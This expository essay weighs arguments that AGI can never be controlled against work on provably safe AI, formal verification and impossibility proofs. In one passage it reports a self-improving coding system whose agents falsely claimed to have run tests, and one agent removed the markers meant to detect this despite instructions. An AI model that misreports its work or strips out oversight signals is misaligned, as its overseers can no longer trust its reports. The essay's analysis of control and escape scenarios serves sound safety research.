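Here *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, where positive is good. The power of the control system grows as x^a, and the amount that needs controlling grows as x^b. If *b* is greater than *a*, the effect is negative for every *x* above 1. Petillo's second premise is that an AI with *x* below 1 is too weak to prevent other disasters, such as someone else building a more dangerous AI.

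The formula clarifies what Petillo would have to prove, but it assumes that control and the need for it are equal at *x* = 1. Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, but the control system starts out ten times as powerful. Then y = 10x² − x³, which is positive until *x* reaches 10. The need for control still grows faster, but an AI can be much more capable and still be safe. A proof therefore has to include the starting strengths as well as the growth rates, and show that any useful AI is past the point where the need for control overtakes the control available. Petillo says he isn't sure what would prove either of his premises.

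One of Ellen's critics found the evolutionary picture valuable but thought that claiming logical necessity weakened it. Ellen compared the critic to someone who replaces the axioms on a mathematician's blackboard and then judges the proof. This complaint would be fair if the critic had ignored a derivation, but neither Ellen's essay nor Petillo's derives the claim that correction must lose. The critic therefore seems right that the argument describes a plausible tendency rather than a necessity.

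Petillo comes close to agreeing. He accepts that an AI's values also influence its development, and says researchers could investigate the relative strength of the different forces. That would be sensible research, and it might show that selection is the stronger force in some kinds of machinery but not in others.

### Space, symbiosis and sacred cows

Some people expect advanced machines to leave the Earth alone, since the rest of the solar system has plenty of energy and materials. Petillo, in *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian* (2024), says this is somewhat intuitive if one imagines AGI as a very smart robot. Ellen instead imagines a changing population of parts. He compares hoping that it will leave to hoping that an invasive species in Australia will decide to move to another island. Even if some machines left, others could stay to use the Earth's resources and avoid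 the effort of the journey.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines would naturally drift away. But rabbits can't coordinate, whereas an AI might keep its factories on other planets and remove any that appeared on Earth. Ellen answers that selection would work against such coordination, which again assumes that selection would overcome correction. He also dismisses AI that stays in outer space as an irrelevant edge case, which is reasonable in a forecast but not in a proof about every possible AI.

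Evolution can also lead to symbiosis. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Ellen replies that past partnerships between organic lifeforms tell us little about partnerships between people and machines. Landry's main argument against such a partnership is that people would have nothing to offer machines. In Roman Yen's summary, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, humans trade physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Machines would do the first two better and have no use for human reproduction, so they would have no reason to maintain a barrier between their environment and ours. Yen adds that the barrier would have to be perfect forever, because a single pinhole could let through machines that multiply until nothing organic is left.

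The pinhole claim assumes that nothing would remove the machines once they got through, which in the model means setting *c* to zero on the human side. One reader also objected that Landry had only restated the ordinary alignment problem. If machines have no use for people, their builders have to make them care about people directly, and Landry had not shown that this is impossible.

According to a reply defending Landry's argument, two kinds of agents stay aligned only to the extent that they share a metabolism, meaning a way of getting and using energy. But sharing a metabolism doesn't ensure peace. Humans outcompeted chimpanzees, as Yen's own summary mentions, even though their metabolism is very similar to ours. Cooperation is also possible between species with different metabolisms, since many plants and animals depend on each other but get their energy in very different ways.

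Machines' values might also keep them from taking an advantage. One of Ellen's critics asked why there are still cows in India. Hindus could eat them, but most regard them as sacred, and this restraint has lasted a very long time. A machine civilisation might likewise have a lasting taboo against exploiting the Earth.

Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms. He added that cows and people need nearly the same environment, that cows give milk, and that some people in India slaughter cows anyway. He said that virtually every part of the machines would have to show restraint, because any that did not could keep growing until everyone was dead. Another commenter noted that the taboo may also have practical benefits, since a sacred cow can graze on other people's land, which helps families who own little.

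As Ellen says, the example is weak evidence about machines, but it shows that a population can keep a rule that burdens its members for many generations. And 4,000 years is much longer than the few centuries in which he expects machines to kill everyone. His demand for nearly universal restraint also assumes that nobody stops those who break the rule. In the model, enough enforcement keeps rule-breakers rare, so the remaining question is whether a few of them could kill everyone.

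### Selection among AI systems so far

Nobody has built machinery that reproduces without people, so researchers have no direct evidence about how it would evolve. *Evolving AI* (2026), an April blog post, distinguishes programs that simulate evolution from AI systems that can evolve themselves, and says the second kind is the one to worry about. In simulators such as Avida and Tierra, pieces of code mutate, reproduce and compete for resources. Ellen warns that evolution in a closed virtual world works differently from evolution in the physical world. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* (2025), he agrees that evolution is a crude and slow algorithm but says it is also a physical process that happens outside the computer.

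The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, is a small, supervised example of AI that evolves itself. It keeps a collection of AI agents that write software. It repeatedly chooses one, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks, and adds that version to the collection if it works. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a test of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

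Some agents claimed to have run tests that they had never run. The researchers tried selecting for agents that didn't do this, using markers in the agents' output to detect false claims. One agent did well by removing the markers, although the researchers had told the agents not to. This is the kind of escape from detection that Ellen predicts, and it appeared in a short experiment. But the researchers had kept a record of every change, so they noticed what the agent had done.

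In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry (2025) argues that the danger from a superintelligent machine depends on whether it evolved through natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. He and the philosopher Simon Friederich compare today's AI development to domesticating animals, because people decide which systems to keep and can select for obedience. They agree that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous.

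Ellen is writing about those AIs, so domestication is reassuring only while someone keeps doing the selecting. Perhaps an AI could take over the selecting from people. To find out whether it could keep this up for centuries, researchers would have to measure how quickly harmful variants spread in self-maintaining machinery and how reliably the AI removed them, and nobody has yet measured either.

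## Proofs that control is possible and the burden of proof

A single AGI that kept the risk of extinction tolerably low for hundreds of years would refute the claim that AGI control is impossible, so someone who doubts the claim does not have to answer every argument for it. To count against Ellen, that AGI would have to be fully autonomous in his sense. An unbuilt design would be enough if it came with a convincing proof that it would keep the risk that low.

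Nobody has such a design. The closest work consists of proposals for obtaining the proof and finished proofs about much simpler machines.

### Provably safe systems

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose that people run powerful AI only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets their requirements.

Their plan relies on the fact that a proof can be hard to find but easy to check. Factoring 30,031 into 59 × 509 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. A superintelligence might find proofs that no human could, and it might try to deceive people, but it cannot give a correct proof of something false. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both the program and the proof, and trust only a small, simple checker.

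The checker would be built into the hardware. Computer chips would run only programs that had a valid proof, and similar devices would control drones, laboratories and factories. If a terrorist wanted an AGI's help to release a deadly virus, the plan would have to get past the design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesiser and the drones, each of which would work only with a proof of safety.

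Tegmark and Omohundro say that running a forbidden program on such hardware would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, reversing Yampolskiy's comparison. But chips, unlike laws of physics, have manufacturing faults, and an AI that makes its own parts might make chips without the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to secure chip factories and their supply chains as well, under worldwide standards. For the self-maintaining machinery Ellen has in mind, the proof would also have to cover the machines that build the checkers.

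They postpone the hardest requirement, which is to state "don't drive humanity extinct" in a formal language. They suggest starting with easier requirements, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put this plan and several related ones into a common framework. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. A guaranteed safe AI has three components:

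- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces evidence, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

In the numerical example of feedback control, the world model is the doubling rule with disturbances of at most 0.25, the specification is the safe range for x, and the evidence is the short proof that x stays in that range if it starts close enough to zero.

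The framework also allows an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never happens, so it suits a δ above zero. But the world model has to include every future effect that matters for safety, and Ellen thinks nobody can model an AGI's effects that completely. The model may, however, exaggerate what could go wrong instead of predicting it. In the example, nobody has to predict any of the disturbances, but it must be true that none exceeds 0.25.

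Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide such guarantees. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about one per million miles. This estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, but people may start to drive more aggressively around such cars. Over a long period, powerful AI would itself create situations that no test had covered.

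The main objection is that a proof applies to a model, and the real world may differ from that model. If a real disturbance reaches 0.6, the system in the example can leave the safe set even though every step of the proof is correct. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in the lander's own software would not make it fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself or the effects of a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

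Living things are much harder to model than landers. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a whole human body, with about 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proving DNA safe would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

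One commenter called Dickson's reading uncharitable because some of the proposals address an easier question. For example, it might be possible to prove that a DNA synthesiser will not make certain known pathogens, and the proof would not require simulating human bodies. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but a list of them would not catch a virus that an AGI had just invented.

Dickson concludes that strong guarantees against major AI threats are unlikely in the near term, which seems right, but this does not help prove that control is impossible. Like a safety proof, an impossibility proof would be about a model of the world, with its own assumptions about how machinery evolves and what controllers can do. Anyone who rejects safety proofs because the real world is too messy to model should reject Ellen's proposed theorem for the same reason.

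Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. He supports this partly with a quotation from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI will stay close to its original goal. Goertzel points out that physicists may revise the physics on which the proof depends. He does make an exception for a fictitious AGI that would need far too much computing power to be built, so he considers such a proof infeasible rather than impossible in principle.

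### AI controllers that never leave a region

In October 2026, researchers in Hong Kong published proofs that neural networks can keep a system within a set of states forever, at least in a model of that system. In *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, Song, Wang and Yang (2026) trained 20 networks to control a pendulum, 20 to balance a pole on a moving cart, and five to fly a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically. For each network, they looked for a region of states that the system never leaves once inside. If the region contains no unsafe states, it lies within the viability kernel.

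Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a simple box as the candidate region.
2. Train a second, reversible neural network to distort the space of states, so that a region which the controller can hold takes the shape of the box.
3. Use a verification program to prove that every state in the box leads, one step later, to another state in the box. The same is then true of the step after that, and so on forever.

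The method worked for all 45 controllers. Song and colleagues also adapted an earlier method, which found no region for any of them. However, its inventors had designed it to adjust the controller during the search, which was not allowed here.

These systems are very small. The controllers have 24 or 128 artificial neurons, and two to six numbers describe the machine's state. The proofs are about simulations that advance in discrete steps without random disturbances such as gusts of wind. Someone also has to check separately that the region contains no unsafe states. For the aircraft, the regions had only 0.016% to 0.025% of the volume that experts preferred. The aircraft might still be safe if it started outside the region, but the proof does not cover that case.

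The result shows that some guarantees about a neural network's behaviour can hold forever. But it is far from a counterexample to Ellen's argument, because these controllers do not learn, rewrite themselves or make spare parts.

### Security proofs for 123 software libraries

The other result from October 2026 covers real software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries.

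Programmers often test such libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs that the test program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). By comparison, people needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small core for operating systems.

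The guarantees assume a model of the processor and of the Linux operating system, a fixed amount of memory, and a program that does one thing at a time. In some cases Claude had to repair bugs before it could prove anything. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries, which could still give wrong answers without crashing.

One researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes thought it most likely impossible to prove anything nontrivial about extremely complex systems. These libraries give reason to doubt this, although an AGI would be far more complex. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted that AI would soon be able to write such proofs on a large scale.

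But a guarantee also needs a specification and a model, which easier proofs don't provide. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that verifies software, say in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs. It is easy to specify that a program does not crash, but for an AGI, someone would have to specify human survival and model the Earth over centuries. AI might help with that too, though Dickson doubts that the help would come in time.

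### The Löbian obstacle

An AGI that rewrites itself might also have to prove that its successors are safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a difficulty with this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves of successors much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a system of logic that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let S be any statement. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. So if T could prove that conditional for every statement, it would prove every statement, including 1 = 2. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

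This causes trouble for an AI that relies on T:

1. The AI acts only if it has proved in T that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs.
3. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will first prove in T that each action is safe.
4. To approve the successor, it has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
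5. By Löb's theorem, T cannot prove that this step is always correct, so the AI cannot approve the successor.

The AI could approve a successor that uses a weaker logic, because T can prove that some weaker systems are sound. But each later successor would need a still weaker logic, and in the simplest version of this scheme, the suitable logics eventually run out.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle that let a chain of agents keep approving successors indefinitely. They said this only partly solved the underlying puzzle, and their extension to uncertain environments was very crude. Too much trust in successors causes a separate problem. An agent that has to press a button at some point may prove that a successor will press it and leave the job to that successor. If every successor reasons the same way, no agent ever presses the button.

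Later work replaced certainty with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to treat its own future judgements as reliable. The algorithm is much too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so they don't limit the risk of any particular rewrite.

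The obstacle limits what an AI can prove about successors that share its logic, but it does not show that a self-modifying AGI must become unsafe. Engineers have at least two ways to avoid it. For example, if they expect no more than a million rewrites, they can start with a logic that can prove a slightly weaker logic sound, which can do the same for the next, and so on a million times. An AI meant to run for hundreds of years would need only a finite number of these logics.

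People can also approve the AI's successors themselves. Suppose the AI may build any successor that keeps the same rule and the same proof checker. People who trust T can then reason from outside that every AI in the chain acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, so every action is safe. This requires assuming that T's proofs are reliable, which the AI cannot prove, but mathematicians routinely make such assumptions. Melo's alignment by construction and Scrivens's verified gate also rely on a check that stays fixed while the AI changes, and they carry the same risk that the check's assumptions fail.

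### Are humans an example?

Some people answer Ellen by pointing to humans, who have general intelligence, learn all their lives and maintain themselves. Most humans care whether other people live, so they argue that intelligence can be aligned with human values.

The usual reply is that humans share the same basic needs. A person who poisoned the air would have to breathe it too, while a machine would not. Humans are also roughly equal in strength, cannot copy themselves, and die within about a century. When a few people have gained far more power than everyone else, the results have often been terrible, and dictators have killed millions of people who shared their needs.

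The human example refutes arguments that rely on intelligence alone, but not Landry's argument, which assumes that machines have different needs from people. But anyone who replies that people share needs has accepted that intelligence itself is not the obstacle. They would then have to prove that nothing else, such as values or enforcement, can do for machines what shared needs do for people.

### Who has to prove what

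Yampolskiy is right that nobody has proved the control problem solvable. This is a fair criticism of researchers who take a solution for granted, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that control is impossible. Fermat's last theorem was true even though mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. For the same reason, the lack of an impossibility proof does not show that control is possible.

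In an argument, whoever makes a claim has to support it, so Ellen and Tegmark each have to support their opposing claims. In policy, the burden of proof often falls on whoever wants to expose other people to a danger. For example, a company that wants to sell a drug has to show that it is safe enough. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses this comparison to argue that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. Dalrymple and colleagues also put the burden on developers once an AI's risks or capabilities pass certain thresholds.

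This seems reasonable for a technology that might kill everyone, because extinction is permanent, unlike a delay that turns out to be unnecessary. Someone who thinks control has an even chance of lasting already has a strong reason to wait, even without a proof that control is impossible.

The comparison with drugs is limited, however, because companies measure a drug's risks by giving it to volunteers, and nobody can test the risk of extinction that way. A safety bound for AGI would have to come partly from models, which are open to Dickson's objection. If regulators demanded a proof that made no assumptions about the world, no AGI developer could provide one, just as no bridge builder could. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later helped to bring the rate below 0.4%. Regulators would therefore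 have to decide what evidence is good enough.

Waiting could also delay cures for diseases that AGI might help to find, and a less careful developer might build AGI first. These are reasons to think hard about how long to wait and how to enforce a ban, but they do not make control any more likely to last.

In October 2025, hundreds of people signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which follows this precautionary reasoning. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, published the statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, four Nobel laureates besides Hinton, and two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. In a poll of 2,000 American adults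 that the institute released the same week, 64% wanted work on superhuman AI to stop, either until someone proves it safe or for good.

SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) refers to AGI in its headline, but the signed statement is about superintelligence. The statement requires a scientific consensus rather than a proof, and it does not claim that control is impossible. Its proposed ban would end if its conditions were met, whereas Ellen thinks no sound case for safety could ever exist, so one can sign the statement and reject his thesis.

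### "Control Inversion"

Aguirre, who also co-founded the institute, makes the case for restraint in more detail in *Control Inversion*, the essay with the comparison to a slow chief executive. Aguirre says that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand the AI, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three arguments that this is essentially unattainable for superintelligence:

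- Control sets people against an opponent that is faster, more strategic and more capable than they are.
- Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would think so much faster and more deeply that control over it would be impossible or meaningless.
- Companies and countries are racing each other, and they have economic reasons to hand over more and more decisions.

The second argument is about a stricter kind of control than Ellen's. People could lose this stricter control while the world stayed in the safe set. The third argument depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so it supports a forecast that different policies could change.

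Aguirre also writes that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory, through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and make more capable only gradually. To do this, they would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities. If this approach can work, the claim that no method can control any AGI is false. His warning would still apply to the companies now racing to build superintelligence, because they are not following it.

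## How to judge an impossibility proof

Some of the many impossibility proofs in other fields turned out to show less than readers thought. The derivation was usually correct, and the problem was either a premise or a misunderstanding of what the theorem covered.

### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics predicts how often each result of a measurement will occur, but usually not which result a particular electron will give. Some physicists suspected that electrons differ in ways the theory leaves out, and that these "hidden variables" determine every result. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that no theory with hidden variables could agree with quantum mechanics.

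Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, trace the proof to four assumptions. The disputed one is that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even for quantities that nobody can measure together.

Electron spin shows how the proof uses this assumption. In suitable units, the spin along any direction always comes out as +1 or −1. Let X be the spin towards the east, Y the spin towards the north, and D the spin towards the north-east. Nobody can measure any two of these at once, but quantum mechanics treats D as (X + Y)/√2, and averages over many electrons obey this rule. A small version of the proof then goes as follows:

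1. Assume that hidden variables fix X, Y and D for each electron.
2. Take a group of electrons with the same hidden variables. They all give the same results, so the group's averages are simply those results.
3. By the assumption about sums, D = (X + Y)/√2 for this group.
4. But X and Y are each +1 or −1, so the right-hand side is √2, 0 or −√2, while D is +1 or −1. This is a contradiction.

The mistake is in step 3. The rule about sums holds for electrons in an ordinary quantum state, but it need not hold for smaller groups that share hidden variables. The groups only have to give the right averages when mixed together. For example, if X, Y and D all average zero over the whole mixture, the mixture obeys the rule even though no single electron does.

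The German philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935. *Challenging the gospel* (Seevinck, 2016) says that von Neumann's proof had "cult" status and that her criticism had no impact. In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that matches the predictions of quantum mechanics, which the proof was supposed to rule out. John Bell made the same criticism in 1966 without knowing of Hermann's, and later called von Neumann's oversight "silly".

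Von Neumann also has defenders. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, argues that Bell misread the argument, and Dennis Dieks agrees. They take the rule about sums as a definition of what X + Y means when X and Y can't be measured together, and a definition can't be false. According to *von Neumann’s Theorem Revisited* (2021), they think the proof shows only that viable hidden-variable theories cannot be theories in Hilbert space, the mathematical setting of quantum mechanics. Mermin and Schack reply that another of the four assumptions already defines the sum, so the rule is a further claim that could be false. On either reading, the theorem does not exclude every hidden-variable theory.

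Bell then repaired the proof. He kept the rule only for quantities that people can measure together, and with a longer argument he could still rule out some hidden-variable theories. He then questioned one of his own premises, that a measurement's result does not depend on what else one measures at the same time.

Von Neumann applied a rule that held for every measured quantum state to hypothetical states that nobody had measured. Landry and Ellen similarly apply what biologists know about living things to machinery that nobody has built. They may be right, but they need separate evidence for this step.

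### Marked rulers and voters' scores

A correct impossibility theorem can also depend on which tools it allows. In classical geometry, a straightedge can only draw lines and a compass can only draw circles. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts with these tools. For example, trisecting a 60° angle would mean constructing the length x = cos 20°, which satisfies 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0. The tools produce only lengths that can be calculated from whole numbers by arithmetic and square roots, and no solution of this equation is such a length.

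With two marks on the straightedge, the task becomes possible. A construction traditionally credited to Archimedes works for any acute angle:

1. Draw a circle around the corner of the angle, O, with a radius equal to the distance between the marks. The sides of the angle meet the circle at A and B.
2. Extend the line AO beyond O.
3. Lay the ruler through B and slide it until one mark, C, is on the circle and the other, D, is on the extended line.

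The angle at D is then a third of the original angle. To see why, call it *t*. The lengths DC, CO and OB are equal, so triangle DCO also has the angle *t* at O. The angle BCO is therefore 2*t*, and so is the angle at B. The original angle is the sum of the angles at D and B, which is 3*t*.

Wantzel's theorem also does not rule out trisecting particular angles, such as 90°, or coming very close. Repeated halving can approximate a third of an angle because the sum 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … approaches 1/3. Ten halvings trisect 60° with an error of less than 0.02°. A theorem about AGI would likewise have to specify which tools the controller has, which AGIs it covers, and how much error it allows.

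Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about voting depends on what voters may write on the ballot. Suppose three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no consistent order. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method can turn every set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing two options only by how voters rank those two, and avoiding making one voter a dictator.

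But suppose the voters give scores out of 10:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Second voter | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Third voter | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 23 | 13 |

The overall order is B, A, C, and adding scores meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. But it works only if an 8 from one voter means the same as an 8 from another. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility returns if each voter's scale is private. Voters can also exaggerate their scores. Extra information can therefore remove an impossibility only if it is the right information, and this also applies to a certifier that may read an AI's parameters.

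Some researchers use Arrow's theorem to argue that nobody can align an AI with everyone's preferences. That argument does not directly apply to survival, because keeping people alive does not require an overall ranking of everything they want.

### A survey of impossibility results

Brcic and Yampolskiy collected more than 40 impossibility results relevant to AI, from fields including mathematics, physics and economics. For each, they recorded whether anyone has proved it and whether it concerns formal models or systems that learn from data. They also sorted the results into five categories by the mechanism behind them:

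- *Deduction* covers limits on what rules can prove or compute, such as Rice's theorem.
- *Indistinguishability* arises when different causes produce the same observations. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Behaviour alone can't separate goals from skill.
- *Induction* covers limits on learning from finite evidence. The "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.
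- *Trade-offs* arise when several desirable properties cannot all hold, as in Arrow's theorem.
- *Intractability* means that a solution would take more time, memory or other resources than anyone has.

Knowing the mechanism behind an impossibility result helps in looking for a way around it. The no-free-lunch theorems, for instance, treat all problems as equally likely. But real problems have structure, and a method that suits that structure can do much better than others. A limit due to indistinguishability may disappear if someone can justify a further assumption about the system.

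Brcic and Yampolskiy found in their survey that some of the theorems are too specific or rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use. They list the law of requisite variety as proved "under perfect information and infinite speed". The argument that superhuman AI is unpredictable relies on an unstated definition of "superhuman", and it does not rule out predictions that are imperfect but good enough. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark the proofs of their three new theorems as sketches.

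The paper, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, to his credit, is just as frank about his own proof that AI is uncontrollable. That proof uses the order "Disobey!", and the paper describes it as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". The paper also notes that the proof would rule out a person's control over himself, calls this counterintuitive, and calls for more research on what explicit control assumes.

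They conclude overall that nobody can have a 100% guarantee of safety, partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. But they say probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and ask how strong a guarantee would be enough. If such guarantees are attainable for AGI, Ellen's claim of uncontainability is false. But the survey does not show how to get one for AGI, so it leaves the question open.

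### What a machine check settles

A computer can check whether a proof's steps follow, and AI has made this much faster. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Anyone with a fully written proof about AGI could therefore probably have its logic checked soon.

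A large release of AI-written mathematics shows why it is useful to check proofs by computer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the papers came with code for the proof checker Lean, but the three withdrawn papers did not, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean mathematics blog Xena. Lean would not have accepted a proof with a wrong sign in a step that mattered.

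Lean can check a proof, but it can't check whether the statement proved is the one people care about. Xena gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because Lean may accept a proof that shows very little.

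A file may also prove a different theorem from the paper's. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main result. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never said the code proved more.

Definitions can be hard to check even in pure mathematics. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions. Terms such as "fully autonomous" and "survive" would be even harder to check, because one has to compare them with the world as well as with a textbook.

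An AGI theorem would also need premises beyond the usual axioms of mathematics. Lean would accept a tidied version of Rudnick's proof if someone entered "no human can limit a superintelligence" as an axiom. It would accept von Neumann's derivation too. If the premises contradicted each other, it would accept any conclusion. However, Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, so readers could stop arguing about the logic and examine the axioms.

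### The dispute over Landry's work

No such list exists yet for Landry's argument, and people disagree about whether the argument deserves their time. The dispute became heated in the comments on *why stop ai is barricading openai*, a forum post about the protest group StopAI. One commenter said the arguments Ellen endorses have the classic signs of crankery. The commenter cited Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who had read some of Landry's writing and thought scientists would probably see it that way.

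The critic mainly complained about the language of Landry's 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*. It uses words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in unusual senses, and the critic couldn't understand even a shorter version. The critic argued that pseudoscientists often write at length in a form nobody can follow, then say that anyone who disagrees has misunderstood. The burden is therefore on the author to be clear.

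Ellen answered that he had never claimed a mathematical proof. The split lines that the critic compared to a poem are there to make each claim easier to parse. He said Christiano had misread a statement of the conclusion and dismissed the whole project. In Ellen's view, an argument that surprises a whole field will be unfamiliar and take time to check, because otherwise someone in the field would already have found it. He also asked why Anders Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank.

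The history of von Neumann's proof gives each side some support. Hermann was right and physicists ignored her for three decades, so a poor reception does not show that an argument is wrong. But they ignored her partly because von Neumann was eminent, which is a reason not to rely on Sandberg's reputation either. Hermann had also named the exact assumption she rejected, so any physicist who read her could check her objection.

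Ellen compares Landry's result to the CAP theorem, which computer scientists resisted at first. The theorem is that a database spread over several computers cannot always give current answers, always respond, and keep working when the network splits. CAP is much easier to check than Landry's result, because its proof is essentially one short example. Suppose the network splits between two computers and someone enters new data on one of them. If someone then asks the other for that data, it has to give an old answer or none.

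The critic conceded that a superficial look can't show that a work has no value, and expected a paper by Landry and Sandberg to be respectable. But the critic guessed that it would prove something like Rice's theorem, from premises too strong for us to learn much about real AI from the result. Ellen conceded that nobody can expect researchers to check the argument in Landry's own framework, and that somebody has to translate it. Until someone does, with every step written out, readers seem to have no reason to call the argument refuted, or to accept its conclusion just because nobody has found an error.

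### Eight tests

These tests apply to any claimed proof that AGI cannot be controlled. The seventh is a good place to start, because readers can often apply it without following the proof.

1. *Do the definitions stay fixed?* If "control" means one thing in the premises and another in the conclusion, the conclusion does not follow. Rudnick narrowed his definition when he met a counterexample.
2. *Are the quantifiers explicit?* The proof should say which AGIs, which methods, what horizon and what level of risk it covers. Wantzel's theorem is about 60°, and someone who forgot this might think that nobody can trisect 90°.
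3. *Can someone else check every step?* A gap is easiest to miss where the author finds the step obvious. A short proof in plain words is enough, and Lean can help with a long one.
4. *Could the other premises all be true together?* If they already contradict each other, the contradiction has nothing to do with control. The best evidence is an example in which they all hold. In the system whose deviations double at each step, one can simulate disturbances of 0.6 and see that nothing about the system itself is contradictory.
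5. *Does each premise have support that does not depend on the conclusion?* Otherwise the proof assumes its conclusion.
6. *Does the controller have every tool that a real one would have?* Real controllers can refuse doubtful requests, read an AI's code and use other machines. A proof that forbids this is about an unmarked straightedge.
7. *Would the proof also rule out things that work?* If it implies that nobody can control a dog or build a reliable bridge, then either a premise is false or "control" means something that people can do without.
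8. *Which premise breaks the proof when one weakens it slightly?* Allowing a small risk is a good first try. If a small change removes the contradiction, everything depends on whether the original premise is exactly true.

The table applies the tests to the main arguments.

| Argument | Does well on | Falls short on | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
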